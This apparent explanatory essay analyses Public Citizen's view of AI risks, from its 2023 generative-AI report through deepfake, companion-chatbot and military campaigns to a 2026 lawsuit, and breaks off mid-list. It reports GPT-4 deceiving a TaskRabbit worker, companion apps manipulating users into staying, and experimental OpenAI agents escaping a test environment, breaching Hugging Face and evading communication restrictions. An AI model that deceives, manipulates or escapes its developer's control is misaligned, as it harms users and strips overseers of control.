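# How Public Citizen sees the risks of AI

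## What is Public Citizen, and how did it first describe the dangers of AI?

Public Citizen is a US nonprofit that campaigns for consumers and against corporate power. The lawyer and activist Ralph Nader founded it in Washington, D.C., in 1971 and sat on its board until 1980. It has worked on dangerous drugs, unsafe vehicles, toxic chemicals in the workplace, campaign finance and trade. It has also campaigned on artificial intelligence since 2023, beginning with chatbots and deepfakes, and in November 2026 it sued five companies to stop frontier AI development.

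Public Citizen uses the same tools on AI as on other issues. Its *About Us* page lists research, petitions to regulators, scrutiny of Congress, lawsuits and mobilising activists. A foundation handles research and public education, a sister corporation lobbies and organises, and the group takes no corporate or government money. It counts 1 million "members and supporters", a phrase that doesn't specify how many pay dues. By its own figures, the total roughly doubled from more than 500,000 in *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023), its April 2023 report on generative AI, to more than one million in *From Principles to Policy* (Branch, 2025), written testimony to a House committee.

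Three people matter most for its view of AI. Robert Weissman has led the group since September 2009, first as president and now as co-president with Lisa Gilbert. Before that, according to a biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), he directed a corporate-accountability organisation for fourteen years and edited a magazine about multinational companies for twenty. Rick Claypool is a research director in the president's office. J.B. Branch, a lawyer, leads the group's federal advocacy on AI. He previously held a fellowship in AI safety, according to Berkman Klein Center's *J.B. Branch*. When an interviewer in Public Citizen's *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026) asked whether AI, data privacy or platform power kept him awake at night, he answered "All of them". Asked to choose one policy change, he named stronger enforcement.

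Branch told the House committee that Public Citizen had been at the forefront of responsible AI "long before ChatGPT became mainstream". The oldest work he cites for this is *Sorry in Advance!*, which came out five months after ChatGPT. Claypool and Hunt link to an earlier Public Citizen article on algorithmic racism, but the group's sustained campaign dates from 2023.

### Two camps

Generative AI is trained on huge numbers of human-made examples and produces text, images, audio or video in response to requests in ordinary language. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Some people worry about present harms, the damage AI already does through fraud, discrimination, unsafe chatbots and deepfakes (AI-generated video, audio or images that pass for recordings of real people or events). Others worry about catastrophic risk, the chance that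 AI causes mass death or irreversible damage to society. That could happen through human misuse or through loss of control, where a system acts outside its developer's limits and the developer cannot reliably stop it.

AI-ethics groups work mainly on present harms, civil rights and corporate accountability, while AI-safety groups work mainly on catastrophic risk. In the spring of 2023 the two sides quarrelled in public. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who responded on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited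 their research* reported that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but they complained of "fearmongering and AI hype". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

The dispute continued in May, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) objects that a risk can be "societal scale" without being existential, and presents slow damage, like that done by social media, as the greater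 worry.

### "Sorry in Advance!"

Claypool and Cheyenne Hunt, then the group's Big Tech accountability advocate, published their report on 18 April, between the two statements. Its title comes from Snapchat's message to users when it launched its chatbot My AI. The company said that the chatbot could be tricked into saying almost anything and that users should not rely on its advice, and added "sorry in advance!" Claypool and Hunt saw this as a company releasing a product with known defects and leaving the public to cope with them.

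They sort the harms into five areas. The table gives one piece of Claypool and Hunt's evidence for each.

| Area | What they warn of | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Mass-produced falsehood, deepfakes, fake constituents lobbying officials | Google's Bard produced false and potentially harmful narratives in 78 of 100 trials |
| Consumers | Scams, manipulation, data collection, unsafe therapy bots, market concentration | Scammers with cloned voices took more than $11 million in 2022 |
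| Inequality | Bias, sexual deepfakes, economic gains that bypass workers | A teacher lost her job over fake sexual images of her |
| Workers | Low-paid data labelling, unlicensed use of creative work, automation | Labellers working on OpenAI's data reportedly took home $1.32 to $2 an hour |
| Environment | Energy use and carbon emissions | Generative AI in search may need four to five times the computing power |

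Claypool and Hunt relied on press reports, academic papers, other groups' experiments and the companies' own documents, and ran no tests of their own. Their sources vary a good deal in strength. The evidence on voice-cloning scams includes victims and the amount of money involved. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's trials of Bard showed what the chatbot would write when asked, but not whether such text had misled anybody. On jobs, the main figure comes from a paper OpenAI commissioned, which estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. That measures exposure to the technology, not unemployment, and Claypool and Hunt acknowledge that the estimate may prove overblown.

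Public Citizen was less careful in its press material than in the report. All eleven headings in *A.I. Is Already Harming Democracy, Competition, Consumers, Workers, Climate, and More* contain the word "already". The only incident it cites to show that AI is already influencing policymakers is a flood of automated comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, years before ChatGPT. In the report itself, Claypool and Hunt present the same episode as the work of more primitive software and a sign of what might follow.

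Public Citizen argues against self-regulation partly because it attributes many of the risks less to generative AI than to "profit-seeking corporations". The technology doesn't require abusive data collection, for example; companies collect the data because they want it for marketing. Competition also made the industry less cautious. Microsoft had withdrawn its Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, Facebook had pulled its science chatbot Galactica after three days, and OpenAI had at first held back GPT-2 in 2019, but after ChatGPT succeeded, companies raced to release their products. Official rules could not slow them down at the time, because the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the federal standards institute's guidelines were both voluntary.

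Claypool and Hunt acknowledge that OpenAI and others "appear to be making good faith efforts" to find and limit some harms. They call this insufficient, partly because harm is harder to contain after a product has spread. They also argue that if the changes are to be as large as the industry promises, the public should decide through its democratic institutions what those changes are, how fast they come and how much risk to bear. This argument would hold even if every company were careful, and it seems stronger than their historical one. The phrase "history provides no reason to believe" overstates the historical evidence, since companies backed down in several of their own examples. But those companies mostly did so after an outcry or, for the companion-chatbot firm Replika, an Italian investigation, which tends to support the view that pressure has to come from outside.

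Claypool and Hunt write little about catastrophic risks. They acknowledge "more speculative threats" but say these are not their subject, adding that regulation could prevent "nightmare scenarios" too, by slowing deployment until companies prove a technology safe. They retell one episode from OpenAI's research on GPT-4, in which the model, connected to the internet, hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it said it was not and claimed to have poor eyesight. They present this alongside OpenAI's warning about "power-seeking actions", which they describe as wholly unprompted. A few pages earlier, though, they write that human agency lies behind "every action and direction an A.I. tool takes". The two passages do not fit together well, and Claypool and Hunt do not reconcile them.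 Holding companies responsible is the remedy if people are behind everything an AI system does, but it may not be enough if a system can pursue power unprompted.

### Two calls for a pause

The report ends with the line "Until then, we need a pause." It came out less than a month after the Future of Life Institute's letter made the word "pause" famous. Claypool and Hunt never mention the letter, but Common Dreams covered the two together in *Experts Demand 'Pause' on Spread of Artificial Intelligence Until Regulations Imposed*, and a reader could easily have taken them for one campaign.

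The two proposed pauses differed in scope, length and purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. The laboratories and outside experts were to use that time to write shared safety protocols. Claypool and Hunt wanted a pause that would last until government safeguards were in place, and they aimed it chiefly at the release and spread of products. As their report worded it, a laboratory could still have trained a larger model in private. Public Citizen's separate recommendations cover both development and deployment, calling for an "extended pause" on each. They also propose a federal agency with at least 2,500 staff and the power to require licences before companies train or deploy certain systems.

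Public Citizen and the letter's signatories differed more in their reasons for a pause. The signatories described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before asking whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In its recommendations, Public Citizen bases the case for a pause on "definite risks" and mentions the "extraordinary but more speculative" ones only briefly, as an extra reason. It argues that the downsides of delay are small compared with the harms AI could cause, many of which "may not be remediable".

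Still, the two documents overlap more than the quarrel of that spring would suggest. Both object to leaving such decisions to technology executives, and both ask for a new regulator, ways to tell synthetic content from real, and liability when AI causes harm. Public Citizen had in effect combined the AI-ethics account of the problem with a remedy associated with AI safety. Its intellectual allies were on the ethics side. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute gave feedback on the report, and Claypool and Hunt quote the 2021 paper by Bender and her colleagues with approval. *Generating Harm*, by the privacy group EPIC, similarly lists discrimination, lost privacy and threats to democracy. But Public Citizen wanted to stop the rollout first, while Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had answered the letter by asking for transparency, accountability and protection for workers. On 27 April Public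 Citizen held a conference in Washington called "Hit Pause", with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who wanted a federal AI agency.

### Weissman's ordering of the risks

Weissman (2023) set out the group's position for its members in *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do*, a short article in the September-October issue of the group's newspaper. The article begins with the "science fiction-sounding scenarios" in which AI becomes self-aware and puts its own needs above those of humans. Weissman writes that these "can't be dismissed out of hand", but that other threats are "much more immediate, and much more certain".

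His list of those other threats begins with AI making it easier to design new bioweapons or work out how to build nuclear weapons. He then lists the loss of millions of jobs, tens of millions by some estimates, and junk content that could ruin the internet as a place to share knowledge. Deepfakes come next and take up much of the article. A fake clip released just before an election could spread before the candidate had time to deny it. A politician caught on a real recording could also call it fake, as Weissman thinks Donald Trump would have done with the *Access Hollywood* tape. The last threat, which builds up from the others, is the loss of the social trust that a functioning society needs.

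Weissman ranks the danger of AI acting for itself below the others because it seems to him distant and uncertain. He does not rank dangers by how much harm they could do, since he counts a new bioweapon, which could kill on a vast scale, among the nearer ones. Someone who weighs a danger by multiplying its likelihood by the damage it would do could agree that self-aware AI is distant and uncertain and still put it first. AI-safety groups set their priorities in roughly this way.

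Weissman's test of certainty also fits some items on his list better than others. Deepfakes were circulating in 2023, but he offers no evidence that AI had helped anyone towards a bioweapon, and the job losses are a forecast. By that test, the bioweapon and job-loss risks are closer to the scenarios he set aside than to the election deepfakes.

Weissman also picks the weakest version of the argument about loss of control, which he ranks below other dangers. A system does not have to be conscious to escape its developer's control, and the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter had not said that it did. Claypool and Hunt had described GPT-4 deceiving a worker without suggesting that it was self-aware. Weissman leaves out that example, so his readers see loss of control only in terms of sentience. But he ranks dangers by how near and how certain they are, so his ranking can change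 with the evidence, unlike a refusal in principle to consider catastrophe.

The campaigns Weissman lists at the end match what he emphasizes more closely than they match his list of dangers. They include a petition against election deepfakes, a drive to label all AI-generated content, pressure on the Food and Drug Administration over therapy chatbots, and opposition to Pentagon spending on autonomous weapons. Weissman calls these "only a small sampling" of the work. None deals with bioweapons, the spread of nuclear weapons or mass unemployment, and the word "pause" appears only in the title of the April conference.

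## Which harms does it stress, and how does it tie them to corporate power?

Over the next three years Public Citizen expanded several of the campaigns on Weissman's 2023 list, those on chatbots that befriend or counsel people, election deepfakes and military AI, and added one over who controls OpenAI. In each it makes much the same argument, that companies competing for profit release products before anyone knows whether they are safe, and the public bears the harm. It says that when lawmakers try to step in, the companies spend money to stop them, so the next product comes out under the same conditions.

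Public Citizen has good evidence that companies rush AI products out, mixed evidence on how much harm follows, and the least evidence that corporate money explains the lack of rules. Each claim needs its own evidence. A leaked memo may prove that a company rushed a launch, but not that the product hurt anyone, and a record of donations doesn't prove that the money stopped a bill.

### Branch's six issues

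Branch gave the fullest statement of the argument in his testimony to the House Financial Services Committee on 10 December 2025. He took up six issues:

1. Attempts to undermine state AI laws.
2. The recasting of fairness and civil rights in AI as partisan causes.
3. Politically driven censorship in AI.
4. The exploitation of workers and communities.
5. The risks of AI in finance.
6. Signs of an AI investment bubble.

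Branch connects these harms by looking at who gains and who loses. Towns offer data centres tax breaks and cheap electricity, but the largest centres employ only 100 to 200 people, and households may end up paying for the extra grid capacity. In finance, a lender's software can turn down thousands of applicants without explanation, and trading systems that react to the same data can all sell at once. In his account of the bubble, technology companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on those companies' chips and cloud computing, so demand looks larger than it is. He wants Congress to rule out a bailout in advance.

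Branch's main example under the third issue is the government's purchase of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, despite its record of antisemitic output. This example is more about favouritism and poor testing than censorship. He also attacks a House bill that would let financial companies test AI under relaxed rules. A regulator would have 120 days to answer an application and could extend the review once. If it didn't answer in time, the application would count as approved. Branch objects that the company would no longer have to show that its product is safe.

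Branch tells the committee that AI is displacing workers faster than retraining can help them, but later says its measured effect on productivity is modest and in many sectors close to zero. These warnings are in tension, though both could be true if employers are cutting jobs in the hope of gains that have not arrived. Branch does not argue this. None of his six issues concerns loss of control over AI, though he had little occasion to raise it at a hearing on financial services.

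### Companions and therapists

*Counterfeit Companionship*, which Claypool wrote and Public Citizen published in January 2026, makes the argument in most detail. It examines AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. Some are dedicated apps, such as Character.AI, Replika and Lovey-Dovey. Meta and Musk's company xAI built others into their platforms. The paper also covers general-purpose chatbots, above all ChatGPT, that users come to treat the same way. Claypool draws on surveys, psychological research, lawsuits and press investigations.

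His evidence that companies hurried is strong. Google's managers refused to release a chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas were developing because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said he wanted to push the technology ahead immediately, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". A lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day. Employees complained that this left one week for safety tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Mark Zuckerberg thought his developers at Meta were too cautious, while staff warned that looser safeguards would allow sexual conversations with minors.

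Google's first decision complicates the story a little, because the company held its product back despite having strong reasons to compete. But in 2024 it agreed to pay $2.7 billion to rehire the two founders and license Character.AI's technology.

The evidence of harm is harder to interpret. Claypool lists eleven suicides "attributed to" these products, but much of the detail comes from families' lawsuits, which give one side's account. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so some would have died by suicide whatever it did. The conversations are more informative than the count. In one, ChatGPT discouraged Raine from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed.

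Claypool acknowledges that research on AI companions and loneliness is mixed. A Harvard Business School study found that fifteen-minute conversations with a companion relieved loneliness over a week. OpenAI and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and saw less of other people. Claypool takes this as a sign that the products can make loneliness worse, but lonely people may use them more. A second Harvard study offers more evidence about design. It examined 1,200 attempts to say goodbye to six companion apps, and in 37.4% of them the app responded with a manipulative message to keep the user from leaving, such as one suggesting that the user was neglecting it.

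Claypool's first remedy is to keep AI companions away from children, and Public Citizen has drafted a model state bill to do so. For users generally, he suggests warning labels, time limits and referrals to crisis lines, and he would forbid companies to claim health benefits for these products. He would also put them in a "high risk" legal category like the one in the European Union's AI Act. The bill for minors is a poor match for the deaths he lists, since seven of the eleven people were adults and eight had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. He says vulnerable adults need further protection, but his proposals for them are much less developed.

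User demand also complicates the account. Many users were distraught when Replika disabled intimate conversation and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, and both companies partly reversed course. Claypool sees their distress as dependence that the companies created and then exploited. A company could answer that it gave adults what they asked for. Claypool's comparison with withdrawal from an addictive drug is the best response, but its strength depends on how many users are dependent, which nobody has measured well.

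Public Citizen had already tried an approach that avoids the question of causation. In June 2025 it joined some twenty groups in Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025), sent to the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of all fifty states and the District of Columbia, and to the Federal Trade Commission. The groups accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of enabling chatbots that posed as licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The complaint requires no new law, and it requires much less proof than a claim that a chatbot caused a death, because a licensing board can act against an impostor without finding that a patient got worse.

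### Election deepfakes

Public Citizen's deepfake campaign also started from existing law. A federal statute bars candidates and their agents from posing as speaking for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the statute, to confirm that it covers deepfakes. The first petition failed in 2023 when the commissioners split 3–3. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny*, Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson argued that the agency had no jurisdiction and that the group should go to Congress.

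Public Citizen petitioned the FEC again on 13 July 2023 for a rule against deliberately false AI content about opponents. The rule would have exempted advertisements that carried, in the wording the FEC published, a "clear and conspicuous disclosure", so labelled deepfakes would have stayed legal. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and declined to write the rule in September 2024. It instead issued an interpretation that the statute is "technology neutral" and already applies to fraud committed with AI (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

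In their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard said the FEC's interpretive rule provided "the sought-after clarity". They had a point, because the FEC had accepted Public Citizen's reading of the law. But an interpretation does not have the force of a regulation, and Weissman had dismissed the draft as a punt in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. Even the rule he wanted would have done little about deepfakes from independent groups or anonymous users, since it covered only candidates and their agents.

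States went further, and Public Citizen's *Tracker*, updated on 21 October 2026, lists enacted laws in 33 of them. A court struck down Hawaii's law and the Massachusetts law expired, which leaves 31. The National Conference of State Legislatures also counted 31 in June 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of those, 28 required disclosure, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even if they were labeled. Most of the states passed their laws in 2024 or later. Public Citizen lobbied for such laws, but its influence is hard to isolate because so many legislatures acted at about the same time.

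An enacted law may also do less than the total suggests. A federal court blocked much of one California law, largely because of the risk to satire and other political speech, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that if legislators define AI narrowly, a liar can switch to another tool, and if they define it broadly, they catch ordinary photo editing. They add that election officials now worry less about fake depictions of candidates than about fake evidence of fraud. In California's June 2026 primary, somebody used AI to alter footage of ballot counting. Public Citizen's tracker defines election deepfakes as false depictions of candidates, so a law written to that definition would not cover such a video.

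This campaign fits the argument about corporate power least well of all Public Citizen's campaigns. AI companies supply the tools, but candidates and their supporters make the deceptive advertisements. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), the FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, gave legal and practical reasons for refusing a rule, citing doubts about the agency's authority and its lack of experience with the technology. The clearest case of a company blocking a rule is Musk's X Corp., which used a lawsuit rather than political spending to challenge a separate California law that required platforms to remove deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck the law down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

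### Military contractors

In February 2024 Weissman and Savannah Wooten, who campaigned on Pentagon spending, published *A.I. Joe*, a report on the US military's use of AI. Public Citizen's announcement, *AI Warfighting Is Dangerous, Lethal, Costly Without Protections*, lists dangers that include automated nuclear launches, AI analysis of intelligence that leads to more violence, and battlefield deepfakes. Weissman and Wooten wanted the United States to renounce autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and to support a treaty against them. They also wanted a law allowing only humans to launch nuclear weapons.

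Weissman and Wooten blame a new group of contractors, naming Anduril, Palantir, C3.ai and Rebellion Defense, for pushing the Pentagon towards the technology by lobbying and hiring former officials. They single out Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, as the leading advocate. But the Pentagon had its own motives. It was asking for $300 million for Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones and keep ahead of China. A government that fears a rival's weapons might want autonomous drones even without contractors' lobbying. Their demand that AI money come out of the existing defence budget reflects Public Citizen's older campaign against military spending, and would not make any particular weapon safer.

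### Control of OpenAI

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, so in principle it already had a check on the pursuit of profit. In November 2023 its board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. Weissman wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2024, asking him to investigate whether the nonprofit still served its charitable purpose. If it did not, Weissman wanted Bonta to dissolve the nonprofit and move its assets to independent charities. When OpenAI later planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, Public Citizen pressed Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware, Kathy Jennings, to make sure the nonprofit received full value for what it gave up.

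In October 2025 the two attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. Weissman said the nonprofit's control was illusory because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

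Weissman's objection is consistent with his first letter, but it reveals a problem with what he had asked for. An independent charity with billions of dollars could do a lot of good, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing an unsafe model. Dissolving the nonprofit would have given up a weak check on the company in exchange for money. That makes sense only if the check was already worthless, as Weissman believed, or if government regulation was going to replace it.

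### How much of the money concerns AI?

Public Citizen attributes the lack of such regulation to corporate money. Branch told the House committee that "large tech or electronic companies" had put more than $764.5 million into political spending between 2024 and 2025, nearly half of it from Musk. The number comes from Claypool's *Robo-Trump* (2025), but he describes it as spending by technology executives and investors. His table supports this, listing everything except $1 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz under the names of individuals or couples. Branch also says that over 75% went to Republicans, while Claypool gives 74%.

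Claypool doesn't separate AI-related money from the rest, and much of it had other purposes. Musk gave $351 million, most of it to help elect Trump in 2024. Jeffrey and Janine Yass, who count as technology donors because they invested in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, gave $116 million. The total even includes $50 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gave to Democrats and is one of the largest funders of AI-safety research. Only the $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is labeled "single-issue". Claypool's headline figure of $1.1 billion also includes $314 million that electronics and internet companies spent on lobbying on all subjects, and $48.6 million for Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom.

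Narrower figures would have served Branch better than the $764.5 million. They are smaller but still large, and they count money that donors and clients paid for influence over AI policy. Lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports another $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, claimed $125 million for the 2026 elections, according to Sludge (2026).

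Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) measures AI lobbying by the number of lobbyists rather than by spending. It found that 3,570 federal lobbyists reported work on AI, driverless vehicles or data centres in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. A single mention in one filing was enough for a lobbyist to be counted, and the clients include hospitals, retailers and Netflix, which may want different things from Congress. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge this and note that their search also misses lobbying filed under vaguer headings. Their most useful finding may be that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings, while unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest.

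### Do voters want a crackdown?

If most voters want strict rules and Congress passes none, money becomes a more plausible explanation. Branch cited polling in which 72% preferred to slow AI development and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. He presented these figures as current opinion, but they come from a YouGov poll of August 2023, more than two years before he testified. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter AI rules, sponsored that poll. It sponsored five of the polls in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

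"Crackdown" is Public Citizen's own word and appears in none of the results it lists. The group's most striking number comes from a September 2025 Gallup poll, in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, a view many AI executives would share. Gallup's partner on the poll was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, whom *A.I. Joe* treats as an adversary. Better evidence comes from a harder question in the same poll, on which 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Pew, which has no stake in the matter, found in April 2025 that about six in ten adults worried more about too little regulation than too much.

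The polls support stronger regulation, but not the memo's opening claim that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The closest result comes from an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, in which 57% opposed developing "expert-level" AI under current conditions, but only 17% said nobody should ever develop it.

An industry lobbyist could accept all these polls and still reject Public Citizen's account of why Congress has not acted. People who agree that there should be rules can disagree about what they should be, as the deepfake laws show. Companies also hire lobbyists because legislators are threatening to regulate them, so the increase since 2022 may partly be a response to new bills. Industry spending also often fails. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. In the 2026 primaries,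 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, according to a tally on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But nearly all the candidates backed by Public First Action, a rival fund that favours AI safeguards, won too, which suggests that both funds were good at picking likely winners.

Public Citizen would do better to follow individual bills than to add up donations. One promising case is Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in October 2025 of a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, which Claypool describes as an early win for the industry. Newsom signed a milder law on the same products that day. If lobbying made the difference, it weakened the rules that California adopted, and that is harder to see in a total of donations than an outright defeat would be.

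## How far does it accept that AI could cause a catastrophe?

In court, Public Citizen now accepts almost without reservation that AI could cause a catastrophe. Branch did not include loss of control among the six issues he raised with the House committee in December 2025, but eleven months later Public Citizen joined Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI in suing to stop five companies from building more powerful AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* repeats the companies' own warnings, up to "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet", and adds: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

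Public Citizen covered most of that distance after July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company.

### Criminals with better tools

Until then, Branch's warnings about hacking concerned people who misuse AI. In his testimony, he cited intelligence agencies, regulators and child-safety groups that saw AI as a "force multiplier" for deception and crime. In another statement, made when he was the group's Big Tech accountability advocate, he responded to the case of a hacker who had used an AI model to help extort at least 17 companies. According to Public Citizen, the model helped the hacker find targets, write malicious code and calculate ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Branch called this a "nightmare scenario", a phrase that Claypool and Hunt had used only for speculative threats.

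In spring 2026 Google's researchers reported that criminals had used an AI model to help exploit a "zero-day", a software flaw still unknown to its maker. Public Citizen warned of "catastrophic misuse", and Branch accused AI companies of gambling with "the safety and stability of modern society". He wanted rigorous testing and independent review before companies released a model to the public. The danger he described had grown to cover all of society, but it still came from criminals directing the AI, and a regulator who controlled releases could hope to keep them from getting it.

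### The breach at Hugging Face

Neither point held in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models inside its own research environment. The models ran as agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Some of them reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into a customer's systems at a second company, Modal Labs, which said its own infrastructure was intact. Hetzscholdt adds in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) that the agents found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged the breach, and two AI-safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour.

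Accounts of the attack's scale differ. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* calls the breach "days-long" and mentions one experimental model. Public Citizen referred to a single "rogue AI agent" in July but alleged hundreds by November. These descriptions are mostly compatible, because one model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

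The number of similar incidents is harder to establish because the available figures count different things. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs cite reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The incidents also vary greatly in severity, so a total is a poor measure of how close any of them came to disaster. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and in another, an agent got around a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

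### Branch's demands after July

Branch's first response went further than anything he had asked for in the spring. Public Citizen called for hearings, and Branch wanted the federal government to have emergency powers to pause, contain or disable a model that shows "dangerous autonomous behavior". He was treating the system itself as a source of danger, regardless of who was using it.

The new powers might not have helped much in July. By California's account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and a government cannot switch off an escaped model if even its developer doesn't know it has escaped. Public Citizen also requested oversight before deployment, but that would have come too late because the agents escaped during testing. Mandatory cybersecurity standards for frontier AI were probably the most useful item on its list.

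Over the following weeks Branch used the breach to support the group's older argument against self-regulation. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies had announced a voluntary safety alliance. Branch replied in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that OpenAI's system had "crossed a red line" and that Congress should not wait for "a catastrophic failure". In the same statement, he cited sexual deepfakes made with Grok as another result of leaving companies to police themselves.

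OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others warned in a joint letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* says that "Silicon Valley is the problem" and accuses the companies of hypocrisy for lobbying against rules at the same time.

By September Branch was asking the public to trust some insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, Branch urged, "Believe the researchers and whistleblowers", and added that calls for voluntary pauses were not enough. After OpenAI disclosed six more incidents that month, the group demanded civil and criminal investigation in *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*.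 Criminal hacking laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly, so a prosecutor would need to show what OpenAI's managers knew, which becomes harder the more an agent acted by itself.

In 2023, Weissman judged AI risks by how near and how certain they were. Loss of control now ranked higher by that test because it had been documented. Human extinction had not become nearer or more certain in the same way, so the lawsuit would have to justify the step from loss of control to extinction separately.

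### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

In the headline of *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Public Citizen stresses bioweapons and cyberattacks rather than extinction. It filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court with the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (the trading name of Future Tech Insights). The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI's business and foundation, and two SpaceX entities that develop AI. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

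The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" makes the statute unusually broad, because a plaintiff can borrow a violation of almost any other law and sue over it as unfair competition. A private plaintiff can win an injunction or get its money back, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

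1. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.
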